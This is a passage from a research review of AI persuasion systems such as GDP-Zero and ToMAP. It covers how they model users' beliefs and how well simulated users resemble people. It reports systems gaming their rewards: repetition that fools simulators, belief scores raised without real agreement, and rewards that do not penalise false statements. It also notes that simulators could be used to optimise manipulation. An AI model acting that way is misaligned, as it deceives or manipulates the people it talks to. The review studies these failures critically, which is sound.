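Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, kept the tree search but replaced the hand-built parts with ChatGPT. Their program, GDP-Zero, asks people to donate to the charity Save the Children. Before each message, it chooses among seven dialogue acts, such as proposing a donation. ChatGPT suggests likely acts, writes the system's messages, simulates the user's replies and estimates how well the conversation is going. For this estimate, the program adds a question about donating to the end of the simulated conversation and samples ten answers. It scores each answer from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation and averages the scores.

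The same dialogue act can be worded in many ways, and one improbable simulated reply could distort everything the search builds on it. GDP-Zero therefore identifies each point in the search tree by the sequence of acts leading to it, and keeps several differently worded conversations there.

The search improved replies more under some settings than others. With 10 simulations, which took 36 seconds, ChatGPT as judge preferred GDP-Zero's reply to an ordinary ChatGPT reply 51% of the time. Changing a setting that encourages the search to try new acts raised this to as much as 58% in the same time. Running 50 simulations without that change gave 59%, but took more than 12 minutes. Yu and colleagues also had crowdworkers talk to the systems, using 10 simulations per reply. GDP-Zero, rated by 40 people, scored higher than plain ChatGPT, rated by 35, for being convincing (4.38 against 4.10 out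 of 5) and lower for being manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). The average probability of donating was also higher with GDP-Zero (0.79 against 0.73), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, replaced the tree with one weight *w*(*a*) for each dialogue act *a*. Their program, NRPA-GD, simulates whole conversations and picks each act with probability

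*P*(*a*) = e^*w*(*a*) / Σ e^*w*(*b*), summed over all acts *b*

The method keeps the best conversation found so far and makes the acts in it more likely. For each of these acts *a*, it raises the act's weight by α(1 − *P*(*a*)) and lowers the weight of every other act *b* by α*P*(*b*), where α is the step size. With three equally likely acts and α = 1, one update raises the reinforced act's probability from 33% to 58%.

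NRPA-GD searches for the single best conversation, whereas tree search compares the average results of replies. In the earlier example, NRPA-GD would favour reply X as soon as one simulated user stayed silent, although reply Y is better on average. A language model playing the user will occasionally give in to almost anything, so a search for the best case may favour replies that succeeded by luck.

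A successor, *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives each simulated user a portrait made up of personality traits and a decision-making style. The users can also resist, for example by doubting the charity or promising to donate later. With its deepest search, the program succeeded with 98.5% or 100% of them on the donation task, depending on the underlying language model. The researchers list 32.8% for GDP-Zero, but their comparison uses different language models and, for at least one rival, an easier simulated user. Their program also receives the user's portrait and rehearses on a simulator with that same portrait. It would lack this advantage with a real person, whose portrait it would have to guess first.

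### Estimating what the user thinks

A system can also estimate the user's state of mind and use the estimate directly, without a search. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps. The program classifies the user as unwilling, hesitant or willing, writes a sentence describing the belief behind this attitude, and picks one of nine strategies, such as giving an example or asking about the user's concerns. At each step, it retrieves similar moments from 404 annotated conversations. To choose the attitude and the strategy, it combines the language model's probabilities with how often each option appears in the retrieved examples.

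With the small model Qwen3-8B, the program scored 54.6% on identifying beliefs, compared with 21.8% for GPT-5 and 17.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three identified the user's attitude correctly about 72% of the time. A predicted belief earned a full point if its direction and reasons matched the annotation, and half a point if only the direction did. Guessing a belief's direction at random and never finding the reason would score 25% on average. The two large models scored even lower, which suggests that their answers may not have followed the annotators' conventions, such as carrying unanswered objections forward from earlier turns. The program's retrieved examples follow these conventions, so part of its advantage may come from learning them.

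Knowing what a user believes and wants may not be enough to choose the right argument. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) give the example of two people who both think camping is exhausting and both want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. Suggesting a better tent might persuade the first person but wouldn't address the second person's objection.

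They created 1,000 simulated users with detailed histories of this kind and tested three ways of persuading them. DeepSeek generated the system's messages in every test, while three different models simulated the users. The table gives the percentage of users persuaded.

| Model playing the user | Prompted only to persuade | Plans from inferred beliefs and desires | Adjusts arguments to the user's estimated stance |
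|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 19.5% | 21.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.2% | 34.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 10.0% |

The three methods had succeeded 80%, 81% and 92% of the time on an older set of simulated users played by DeepSeek. Zhuang and colleagues also counted a success only if the user accepted explicitly and without conditions, so the personal histories cannot explain the whole drop. In their test, tracking how far the user had moved helped more than inferring beliefs and desires.

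### How ToMAP predicts objections

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) comes closer to the argument graph by estimating how strongly the user holds particular objections. The name stands for Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader, where theory of mind is the ability to represent what others believe and want, and to use this to predict or influence them. ToMAP adds two modules to a 3-billion-parameter language model, which is small by current standards.

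The first module, the counterclaim predictor, is a prompt that instructs the persuading model to list reasons someone would support the opposite of the persuasion goal, ranked from strongest to weakest. ToMAP uses three of these reasons by default.

The second module, the attitude predictor, estimates how much the user agrees with each counterclaim. A text encoder turns the conversation and the counterclaim into two lists of numbers, and a small neural network uses these to choose one of five levels from "disagree" to "agree". Han and colleagues trained the network on about 25,000 examples from conversations with a simulated user, whose actual attitudes they could get by asking. On new examples, it chose the right level 59.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for GPT-4o and 20% for random guessing. Its mean squared error was 1.62, so its wrong answers missed by roughly two levels.

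The predictions go into the persuading model's prompt. In an example about the office of US vice president, the prompt lists three claims that the user might hold, with the predicted agreement on a scale from 0 to 8:

- the vice president takes over if the president dies or resigns (7);
- the vice president can break ties in the Senate (4);
- the vice president supports the president and represents the country abroad (8).

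The persuading model first writes a plan hidden from the user, then an argument of up to 200 tokens (word fragments). It might attack the claim about the Senate, which the user holds least firmly. In an argument graph, the counterclaims would attack the goal, and the agreement scores would be the user's beliefs in them. But ToMAP has no rule for how much weakening a counterclaim helps the goal, so the model has to learn this in training.

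### The reward and the training

Han and colleagues train the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward depends on how much the simulated user's agreement with the goal changes. Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so the researchers ask the simulated user about both. With answers scored from 0 to 4, the agreement is

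*S* = 0.5 + (answer for the goal − answer for its opposite) / 8

A user who partly disagrees with the goal (1) and fully agrees with its opposite (4) has an agreement of 0.5 − 3/8 = 0.125.

Let *S*₁ be the agreement before the system's argument and *S*₂ the agreement after the user has replied to it. The persuasion reward is

(*S*₂ − *S*₁) / (1 − *S*₁) if agreement rises or stays the same

(*S*₂ − *S*₁) / *S*₁ if agreement falls

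Moving an opponent's agreement from 0.25 to the midpoint of 0.5 earns the system 0.33, while moving a nearly convinced user from 0.75 to 1 earns the maximum of 1. The researchers chose this scaling because they consider it harder to raise agreement that is already high. Smaller terms in the reward penalise repetition, excessive length and incorrect formatting.

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the model in small steps and penalises it for moving too far from the original. Han and colleagues found it difficult to train on whole conversations, so they reward each argument separately. The reward takes into account the user's next reply but not how well the system could answer it. Training therefore undervalues an argument like Y in the earlier example, which provokes more objections than X but ones the system can answer.

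### Results with simulated users

The simulated user in training was Qwen2.5-7B, and the topics came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. For the tests, Han and colleagues added topics from two other collections and two new simulated users, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4. They instructed all the users to disagree at first, and each side spoke three times. The table shows the average rise in agreement, in percentage points. The figures for each user are averages over the three collections.

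| Persuading model | User: Qwen2.5 | User: Llama 3.1 | User: Phi-4 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 | 11.76 |
| Qwen, trained without the modules | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 14.60 |
| Qwen with ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 17.48 |
| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 | 12.37 |
| Llama, trained without the modules | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 | 21.76 |
| Llama with ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 | 24.35 |
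| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 12.54 |

On average, the modules added about 3 points to the Qwen model's score and 2.6 to the Llama model's, and both small models did better than GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. With the Llama 3.1 user, however, the modules lowered the Qwen model's score in all three collections. The attitude predictor was trained only on the Qwen user, so it may have predicted the Llama user's attitudes poorly. But the modules raised the score with Phi-4, which the predictor wasn't trained on either.

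With Phi-4, training without the modules had reduced the Qwen model's score from 21.5 to 16.2, and ToMAP only brought it back to about its starting level. In another test with two larger simulated users, the modules raised the Qwen model's average from 7.7 to 12.1 with Qwen3-Next-80B but made almost no difference with GPT-4o mini (10.9 without them, 10.8 with them).

ToMAP's lead over the version without the modules grew in longer conversations, reaching 10.6 points after ten turns each with the Qwen user. That version stopped gaining after about three turns, and it had also become more repetitive during training. The list of counterclaims probably helps ToMAP by giving it something new to discuss.

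### Which parts of ToMAP matter

Han and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using the Qwen model and the Qwen user. The predictions did not help the untrained model, which averaged 8.2 with them and 8.4 without. GPT-4o improved from 10.2 to 11.7 with the predictions, but it reached 12.1 when the researchers simply prompted it to think for longer. A model apparently has to be trained to use the predictions.

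The model did worse when trained with the counterclaims but not the agreement scores, averaging 11.9 compared with 14.7 when trained with neither. Objections may hurt its performance when it has no information about which ones the user holds.

In another version, the researchers replaced the predicted scores with the simulated user's actual answers. The average was 19.4, hardly better than the 19.2 achieved with predictions, which are wrong 40% of the time. The researchers conclude that the predictor is reliable, but the result could also mean that the model needs only a rough indication of which objections are strong. Training with randomly shuffled scores would show how much accuracy matters.

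To check the measure of success, human experts read 100 conversations and judged the simulated user's final attitude on the five-level scale. Their judgments matched the simulated user's own report 78% of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.725). This supports using the report to describe the simulated user's stance in the conversation, but it doesn't show whether the same arguments would persuade a person.

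### Learning to ask about concerns

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, use the simulated user's state of mind only during training. After each reply, their program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the simulated user three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal. For each question, the program subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", and it averages the three results to get a belief score *B*. The reward for turn *t* is

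(*B*ₜ − *B*ₜ₋₁) / 2

These rewards add up to half the total change in *B*, so the system earns no extra reward by annoying the user and then winning them back. The system also receives a reward for the final decision, from 3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection. A separate model scores the persuader's strategy.

The trained system won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The same model reached 35.8% when trained without the turn-by-turn reward, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model that was only prompted, reached 25.8%. When trained with only the turn-by-turn reward, the model reached 19.2%, because the simulated users became more receptive but often did not commit.

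Without being instructed to, the trained system asked an open question about the user's concerns or constraints in about 80% of its first messages, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision. Its user model remains implicit, but anyone can read much of the relevant information in the user's answers, whereas ToMAP's predictor has to estimate it. The two results are not comparable because the simulated users and the measures of success were different.

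### ChatGPT against a vaccine chatbot

Chalaguine compared ChatGPT with a graph-based chatbot in the PyCon DE talk *Can ChatGPT convince you to get a COVID19 vaccine?* The chatbot came from a 2021 study with people who were undecided about getting vaccinated or unlikely to do so. They typed their objections, a classifier assigned each one to a concern such as side effects, and the chatbot replied with a stored argument. It covered seven concerns at the start and about 20 by the end. Of the 240 people who talked to it, 20% became more willing to get the vaccine.

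Three years later, Chalaguine took ten of these conversations and had ChatGPT write a short reply to each user argument. Crowdworkers who didn't know which system had written the replies then rated how convincing they were in each conversation, from 1 to 5. The chatbot averaged 3.68 and ChatGPT 3.63, and the chatbot's version scored higher in eight of the ten conversations.

In the test, ChatGPT answered each user argument separately instead of holding its own conversation, and the users had written those arguments in response to the old chatbot. Chalaguine also chose longer conversations and left out those in which the old chatbot had quickly run through its three default arguments. This removed some of the old chatbot's worst performances, but in some of the remaining conversations users still complained that it had misunderstood them. The ratings came from people reading the conversations,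 so they do not measure which system would have changed more minds. The results suggest that a few dozen prepared arguments can be enough when most people raise the same objections.

### Checked arguments and traceable choices

A health professional checked the vaccine chatbot's arguments before anyone talked to it. A fixed set of arguments also lets designers test the same argument on many users and remove it if it misleads them. When a language model writes arguments during the conversation, nobody can check them beforehand. ToMAP's prompt forbids unverified information, but its reward does not measure accuracy, so a false statement that raises agreement gets the same reward as a true one.

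The graph also makes the system's choices easier to trace. For each reply from the tuition-fee system, a designer can look up the objection it answers, the alternatives in the graph, and the predicted belief and concern score behind the choice. These estimates may be wrong, but the designer can find the error. GDP-Zero records the dialogue acts it simulated and their estimated values, so a designer can see why it chose an emotional appeal, for example, but not why it used particular words. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the message may not match the planned act. With ToMAP, a designer can read the predicted objections, the agreement scores and the model's written plan. Removing the agreement scores makes ToMAP less persuasive, so they clearly influence it, but this does not show that a particular score led to a particular argument.

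Some designs still rely partly on a fixed stock of messages. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a system that selects a strategy, then retrieves a suitable message from recorded conversations about charity. It can optionally generate new text as a fallback. In the PyCon DE talk, Chalaguine suggested using tested answers for common objections and ChatGPT for more specific ones. Users with unusual objections would then get a relevant reply instead of a default argument, but nobody would have checked that reply.

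## How closely simulated users resemble people

ToMAP and similar programs made most of their gains in conversations with language models that play the user. A system that searches or trains against a simulated user learns what persuades the simulator. If the simulator overrates some messages, the system tends to pick them because they earn the highest rewards.

Suppose a system chooses among 20 arguments, each of which would raise a real user's belief by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The simulator's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The system picks the argument with the highest estimate. The largest of 20 such errors averages about 19 points, so the estimated gain for the chosen argument averages about 24 points, while the real gain is 5. With 1,000 arguments, the estimated gain would average about 37 points and the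 real gain would still be 5.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found that an assistant's gains with a simulated user did not always carry over to real people. They trained AI assistants against different simulators, including a language model told to play a user and a model fine-tuned on real chatbot users' messages. Training against the role-playing model raised the assistant's reward with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side, they preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58.1% of the time. These assistants helped people write and did not try to persuade them, but designers train persuasion systems in much the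 same way.

A simulated user can match people in its final belief, how its belief changes during the dialogue, and its replies. The tuition-fee system's search depends on the final belief and the replies, while the turn-by-turn reward of Liu and colleagues depends on how the belief changes.

### The final belief

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had six language models each simulate the same 391 people in the UK. The participants rated their agreement with three statements, on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, using a five-point scale. For each topic they then read three Reddit comments, rated their agreement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. The models received each participant's initial rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality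 scores, and the same comments.

A model can match people's average rating while still getting most individual ratings wrong. GPT-5 Mini's average final rating was the closest of the six models to people's, differing by only 0.01 points, but it missed individual ratings by an average of 0.82 points, almost a full step on the scale. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest average error on individual ratings, at 0.64 points. All six models changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by less.

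Averaging over many simulated users may cancel out errors about individuals but not errors about arguments, and the models did worse on arguments. For all six models, the correlation between the model's ranking of the comments and the ranking of the person it simulated was between −0.04 and 0.02. People also disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, so there was little common ranking to find. The models' rankings were much more uniform, even though they simulated hundreds of different people, so a designer who relied on them would conclude that one argument works for nearly everybody.

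The models also needed each person's initial ratings. When they had to guess these from the other information, all six got the distribution wrong, and their final ratings then differed systematically from people's. Leaving out the demographic and personality information made no consistent difference. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" in simulations with several rounds. Each round starts from the beliefs the last one produced, so errors can build up even if the first round starts from real data.

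*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses changes of mind that people recorded themselves on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where posters award a delta symbol to replies that changed their view. The researchers collected 2,262 posts in which the poster had awarded a delta to a direct reply. They paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion, for 3,016 pairs. They then instructed eight language models to play the poster, read one reply at a time and judge whether it had changed their view.

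Since half the replies had succeeded, random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Models with similar error rates made very different errors, as these percentages, calculated from the published error rates, show:

| Model | Successful replies it accepted | Unsuccessful replies it accepted |
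|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% |

A system trained against the Gemini model would receive a reward for three out of four of the replies that had not earned a delta from the real author. All eight models became harder to persuade when Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to ask them to predict the author's reaction as outside observers. With the new prompt, the Gemini model wrongly rejected far more replies than it wrongly accepted, and its total error rate hardly changed.

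People and models also responded to different features. Authors were more likely to award a delta to a reply with new content, whereas the models favoured replies that shared more of the post's vocabulary. Only about 60 of the 6,032 replies relied on emotion alone, and these persuaded 42% of authors but 24% of the models on average.

Some of the disagreement comes from the data. A reply without a delta may have helped change the author's mind later in the discussion, and the models had no information about the author beyond the post. Chen and colleagues also did not measure how well another person could predict the deltas, so the task may be hard. But the models agreed with one another (kappas from 0.19 to 0.55) more than with the authors. Their judgements therefore share something that people's lack, and comparing one language model with another will not reveal it.

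### The path of belief

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, measured belief during the conversation as well as before and after it. Their platform, PersuasionTrace, recorded 255 conversations between GPT-5 and people in the United States. In nearly all, GPT-5 argued against the participant's initial view, and the participant rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 after each GPT-5 message.

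Moore and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to analyze 84 conversations about the claim that social media are making people stupid. It separated 44 people whose beliefs barely moved, by 4 points on average, from 40 whose beliefs moved by an average of 44 points. The second group moved most at the start and then drifted part of the way back, so a system that measured their belief right after its first argument would overestimate the lasting effect. The researchers had set the algorithm to find two groups, so the result does not show that there are two distinct kinds of people. They add that asking for a rating after every message may change how people respond.

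They then built a simulated user around a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked beliefs with probabilities for how each depends on the others. In the network for the social media claim, one linked belief is that constant use of algorithmic feeds shortens attention spans. The simulated user handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model breaks the message into at most five claims. It scores how far each claim supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it concerns, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
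2. The program updates the linked beliefs.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

The second step calculates two numbers for each claim and each belief it concerns:

*f* = (*φ* / 3) × *r*

*u* = 2(*p* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the claim's relevance to the belief, and *p* is how far the claim supports the persuader's side. Both range from 0 to 1. The claim's rhetorical force *φ* depends on the simulated user, since some respond to logic, some to emotion and some to authority. The program multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + *fu* if *u* is positive, and divides them by 1 + *f*|*u*| if *u* is negative.

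Suppose the simulated user's belief that feeds shorten attention spans is 0.5, and the persuader makes a claim with *φ* = 1, *r* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.9. Then *f* is 0.3 and *u* is 0.8, so the odds are multiplied by 1.24 and the belief rises to 0.55. If the main claim has a probability of 0.66 when this belief is true and 0.34 when it is false, belief in the main claim rises from 0.50 to 0.52.

One language model proposed the linked beliefs in these networks, and another estimated their probabilities by completing the survey answers of an imaginary American adult. The networks therefore represent what language models associate with a claim, which may differ from what the participants associated with it.

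### How the simulators compared

Moore and colleagues compared the Bayesian-network user with a plain language model playing the user, and with a language model whose prompt described the network but which did not use the update rule.

| Measure | Bayesian network | Plain model | Model with network in prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, 0 to 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
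| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | not tested |
| Difference in movement between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | not tested |
| Replay error | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |

GPT-5.4, a language model, assigned the human-likeness scores after reading 50 conversations of each kind and their belief ratings. The 50 human conversations came from a group for which the paper lists only 32. GPT-5.4 scored writing style as well as the belief path. The prompt for the Bayesian-network user gives detailed advice on how to sound natural, whereas the plain model's prompt contains only an instruction to reply as the participant, so style may explain part of the gap of almost 17 points. A simulator that scores slightly higher than real people fits GPT-5.4's standard for human-likeness, but the ChangeMyView results give reason to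 doubt that language models' standards are accurate.

In the repetition test, a simple program answered every time with "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. Both language-model users changed their beliefs more in response to this program than to GPT-5's arguments. In a case about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5 moved the plain model's belief from 0.027 to 0.030, and the repeating program moved it to 0.92. The paper describes the persuader in this case as opposing the claim. Unless the figures measure agreement with the persuader, the simulated user came to believe the claim after being told repeatedly that it was false.

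Repeating a claim had little effect on the Bayesian-network user, partly because the instructions for scoring a message do not count a bare assertion as logic.

Moore and colleagues also had six persuaders, the repeating program and five recent language models, try to persuade each simulator. The repeating program ranked second with the plain model, first with the model that had the network in its prompt, and last with the Bayesian-network user. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much less persuasive with the Bayesian-network user than with the other two. A designer choosing a persuader would therefore get a different ranking from each simulator. The researchers did not test the six persuaders on people, so the correct ranking is unknown, though the repeating program would probably come last.

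The replay test comes closest to a direct comparison with people. The researchers gave each simulator the starting beliefs of a real participant and compared the outcome with that of a participant who had started from similar beliefs. The three simulators' errors are too close to rank, and all are slightly lower than the error from using one person to predict another. These lower errors are not evidence that the simulators are more humanlike than real people, because the test does not show whether a simulator reproduces the variation between people. Suppose half of all people move by 4 points and half by 44. A simulator that always moves by 24 points would miss everyone by 20. A randomly chosen person would also miss by 20 on average, being exactly right half the time and 40 points off the other half. The test also uses only beliefs before and after the conversation, so the evidence that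 the Bayesian network's beliefs follow a humanlike path between those two points comes from GPT-5.4's scores.

### The choice of reply

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 customer service tasks, such as booking a flight through an AI agent. Its index of similarity to people runs from 0 to 100 and combines four measures of the customer's behaviour, the agent's success rate and the ratings given afterwards. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else instead of complaining. A persuasion system trained on such users would rarely encounter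 the annoyance that the meat chatbot caused by asking "Why do you eat meat then?"

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) describes a similar gap for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. Its method narrows the gap somewhat by combining simulators that capture different kinds of behaviour.

*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), which covers charity appeals and emotional support, used a much less demanding check. Three annotators read 50 pairs of conversations and labelled 48% as human, 32% as simulated and 20% as impossible to identify. These percentages don't show how often the annotators were right, and a reply can sound human even if no person would have changed their mind at that point.

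A simulator that resembles people more closely on such an index may not be more useful for training. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, yet Suh and colleagues used the same approach to build the simulator that produced the better assistant. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and underlying models differed, but a designer can't assume that the simulator with the highest score will train the best system.

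### An argument that wins only in simulation

Suppose a persuasion system trains against a simulated user, a plain language model whose belief that tuition fees should stay starts at 0.2. The system can either repeat this claim in every message or explain that graduates repay only once they earn enough. The numbers below are invented, but the simulated user responds much as the plain model did in the censorship case. The reward is the rise in belief divided by the largest possible rise, as in ToMAP.

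| Strategy | Simulated user: final belief | Reward | Person: final belief | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the claim | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Explain the repayment terms | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Training makes the system repeat itself more and more. Its average reward rises towards 0.88 while its effect on people falls to zero. ToMAP's penalty for repetition would stop this strategy, but designers can only penalise flaws they have noticed.

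A system can also exploit the simulated user's belief score without winning the user's agreement. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight of their turn-by-turn reward, the best resulting system raised the score as much as before but won full acceptance in only 30.0% of scenarios, down from 52.5%.

Simulated users can also be harder to persuade than people. In one of Moore and Cooper's experiments, the language model o3 succeeded with 66% of people who were judging by their own preferences, far more often than it would have with a perfectly rational program given the same information. A persuader trained against the rational program would discard many messages that work on people.

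### Checks before training a persuader

For a system that chooses counterarguments, the most important check is whether the simulator ranks the arguments as people do. The designers would show the same arguments to real users with known starting beliefs, record their beliefs and replies after each one, and compare these with the simulator's output. The simulator should at least predict beliefs better than assuming that nobody changes their mind. It should also pass simple tests that need few people, such as checking that simulated users don't change their minds just because an argument is repeated. For the tuition-fee system's three-step simulator, the designers could compare how often real and simulated users tick each objection.

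Such a study needs about 390 people for each argument to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two arguments, if individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 25 points. A designer with hundreds of arguments cannot test every pair, but could test a sample of arguments that includes those the simulator rates highest, since they are the most likely to be overrated.

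Testing a trained system on a simulator not used in its training is cheaper than testing it with people. Liu and colleagues' system won full acceptance from 45% to 75% of simulated users, depending on which of three language models played them. When Suh and colleagues tested assistants with their fine-tuned simulator, the one trained against the role-playing model scored 72.9, while the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5. The original assistant scored 60.9, so the test still credited training against the role-playing model with a 12-point improvement that people did not notice. A second simulator can reveal that a system has adapted too closely to the first, but it cannot replace a trial with people.

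Designers can also train against several kinds of user. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, instructed language models to follow different equations for updating beliefs. A conservative user, for example, ends up somewhere between the initial belief and the result of Bayes' rule:

new belief = *χ* × initial belief + (1 − *χ*) × Bayesian belief

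For example, if the initial belief is 0.2 and Bayes' rule gives 0.5, a *χ* of 0.5 makes the new belief 0.35. Small models trained against a mixture of such users changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian users. Cheng and colleagues measured this on other language models, so the result shows that training against varied users helps with unfamiliar simulators, but not yet with people.

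The designers also have to compare the simulator with people again after training. A trained persuader writes messages unlike those in the original check, and the simulator may no longer be accurate for them.

Passing these checks would also make a simulator more useful for manipulation. Moore and colleagues warn that people could use faithful simulators to optimise manipulation as well as to study it. Someone could test thousands of deceptive messages on simulated people before any real person saw one. They recommend limits on the strategies a persuader may use, human oversight, and tests for deception and exploitation. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the simulated user whether it feels pressured and lowering the reward if it says yes. This would protect people only if the simulated user reports pressure in the same situations as real people would.

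## Does modelling the user make a system more persuasive?

A trial with real people can support three different claims about a persuasion system, and each needs its own comparison. To show that the system persuades, researchers have to compare its users with people who had no persuasive conversation. To show that tailoring arguments to the user makes it more persuasive, they need a second version that lacks information about the user but is otherwise the same. To show that an accurate model of the user's mind explains its success, they also have to vary the model, for example by giving the system another person's beliefs and concerns. If the system persuades just as well with the wrong person's profile, its success doesn't depend on modelling the user accurately.

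Evidence that a language model can persuade people does not show that it models their beliefs. Moore and Cooper cite several studies in which language models changed people's minds, including a 2024 study by Salvi and colleagues in which a model did this better than other people did. They point out that a model can succeed with memorised arguments, standard rhetorical techniques or facts that are new to the listener, none of which requires information about what the listener thinks.

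### The tuition-fee trial

Hadoux and colleagues ran an early test of tailoring with their tuition-fee system. They recruited 261 British adults but lost some to technical problems. Of the rest, 126 talked to the strategic system and 119 to the control system, which gave random replies. Both systems argued against the user's initial view. Before and after the dialogue, users rated their opinion on abolishing the fees from −3 to 3, without the option of 0.

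| Outcome | Strategic system | Random counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the goal | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Users who moved towards the goal | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Users who did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Users who moved away from the goal | 41.3% | 37.0% |

The averages differ by 0.023, or 0.4% of the scale. More users of the strategic system than of the control moved towards the goal, but more also moved away from it. Hadoux and colleagues write that 55.77% of the strategic system's users changed in the right direction, but this figure covers only the 104 complete dialogues, in which the system answered every objection and the user never chose "disagree". The figure for complete dialogues with the control was 49.4%.

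Hadoux and colleagues conclude that the strategic system works better because the change in its users' beliefs was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018) and the change in the control group was not (*p* = 0.84). This does not follow, because two groups can change by almost the same amount and still fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The right test compares the changes in the two groups, and Hadoux and colleagues do not report one. Their appendix compares the two groups' beliefs after the dialogue and finds no significant difference (*p* = 0.99), but that test does not measure how far users moved. It also pools users whom the system pushed towards abolishing the fees with users whom it pushed towards keeping them, so it could miss a real advantage.

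The trial was also far too small to detect such a difference. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.08, more than three times the observed difference. Detecting a true difference of 0.023 would take more than 10,000 people in each group.

The control group's result probably also contains an error. Moving towards the goal meant moving the slider left for users who wanted to abolish the fees, and right for the others. In the control group, both sets of users moved towards the goal on average, by 0.094 and 0.309. Yet the *p*-value is 0.16 for the larger set alone and 0.84 for both sets together, which makes sense only if the test used raw slider movements, so that the two sets' movements partly cancelled out. Combining the published results for the two sets with the directions aligned gives a *p*-value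 of roughly 0.05 for the control and 0.002 for the strategic system. Random counterarguments may therefore have had an effect after all.

Neither result shows that the arguments persuaded anyone, because the trial had no control group that skipped the dialogue. People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, and someone whose first rating was unusually extreme will tend to give a second one closer to the middle. Since the systems always argued against the user's starting position, that shift would count as movement towards the goal even if the arguments had no effect.

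The control also left objections unanswered far more often, so the user model was not the only difference between the two systems. In complete dialogues, the control moved users slightly more than the strategic system (0.203 against 0.165). The strategic system's small overall advantage came from the incomplete dialogues, where it moved users by 0.152 and the control by 0.022. A simple rule to answer every objection might therefore have worked as well as the user model. This evidence is only suggestive, because users' choices helped determine which dialogues were complete. A better control would have run the same search with another user's predicted concerns.

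The abstract of the 2021 preprint calls the strategic system "superior" to the control. The journal version's abstract says only that the study compares the two, but the article's discussion still says that the strategic choices outperform the control. Trials in which the system selected arguments based only on the user's concerns reported larger differences, but the relevance of the replies could explain the largest of these.

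### A game that punishes saying too much

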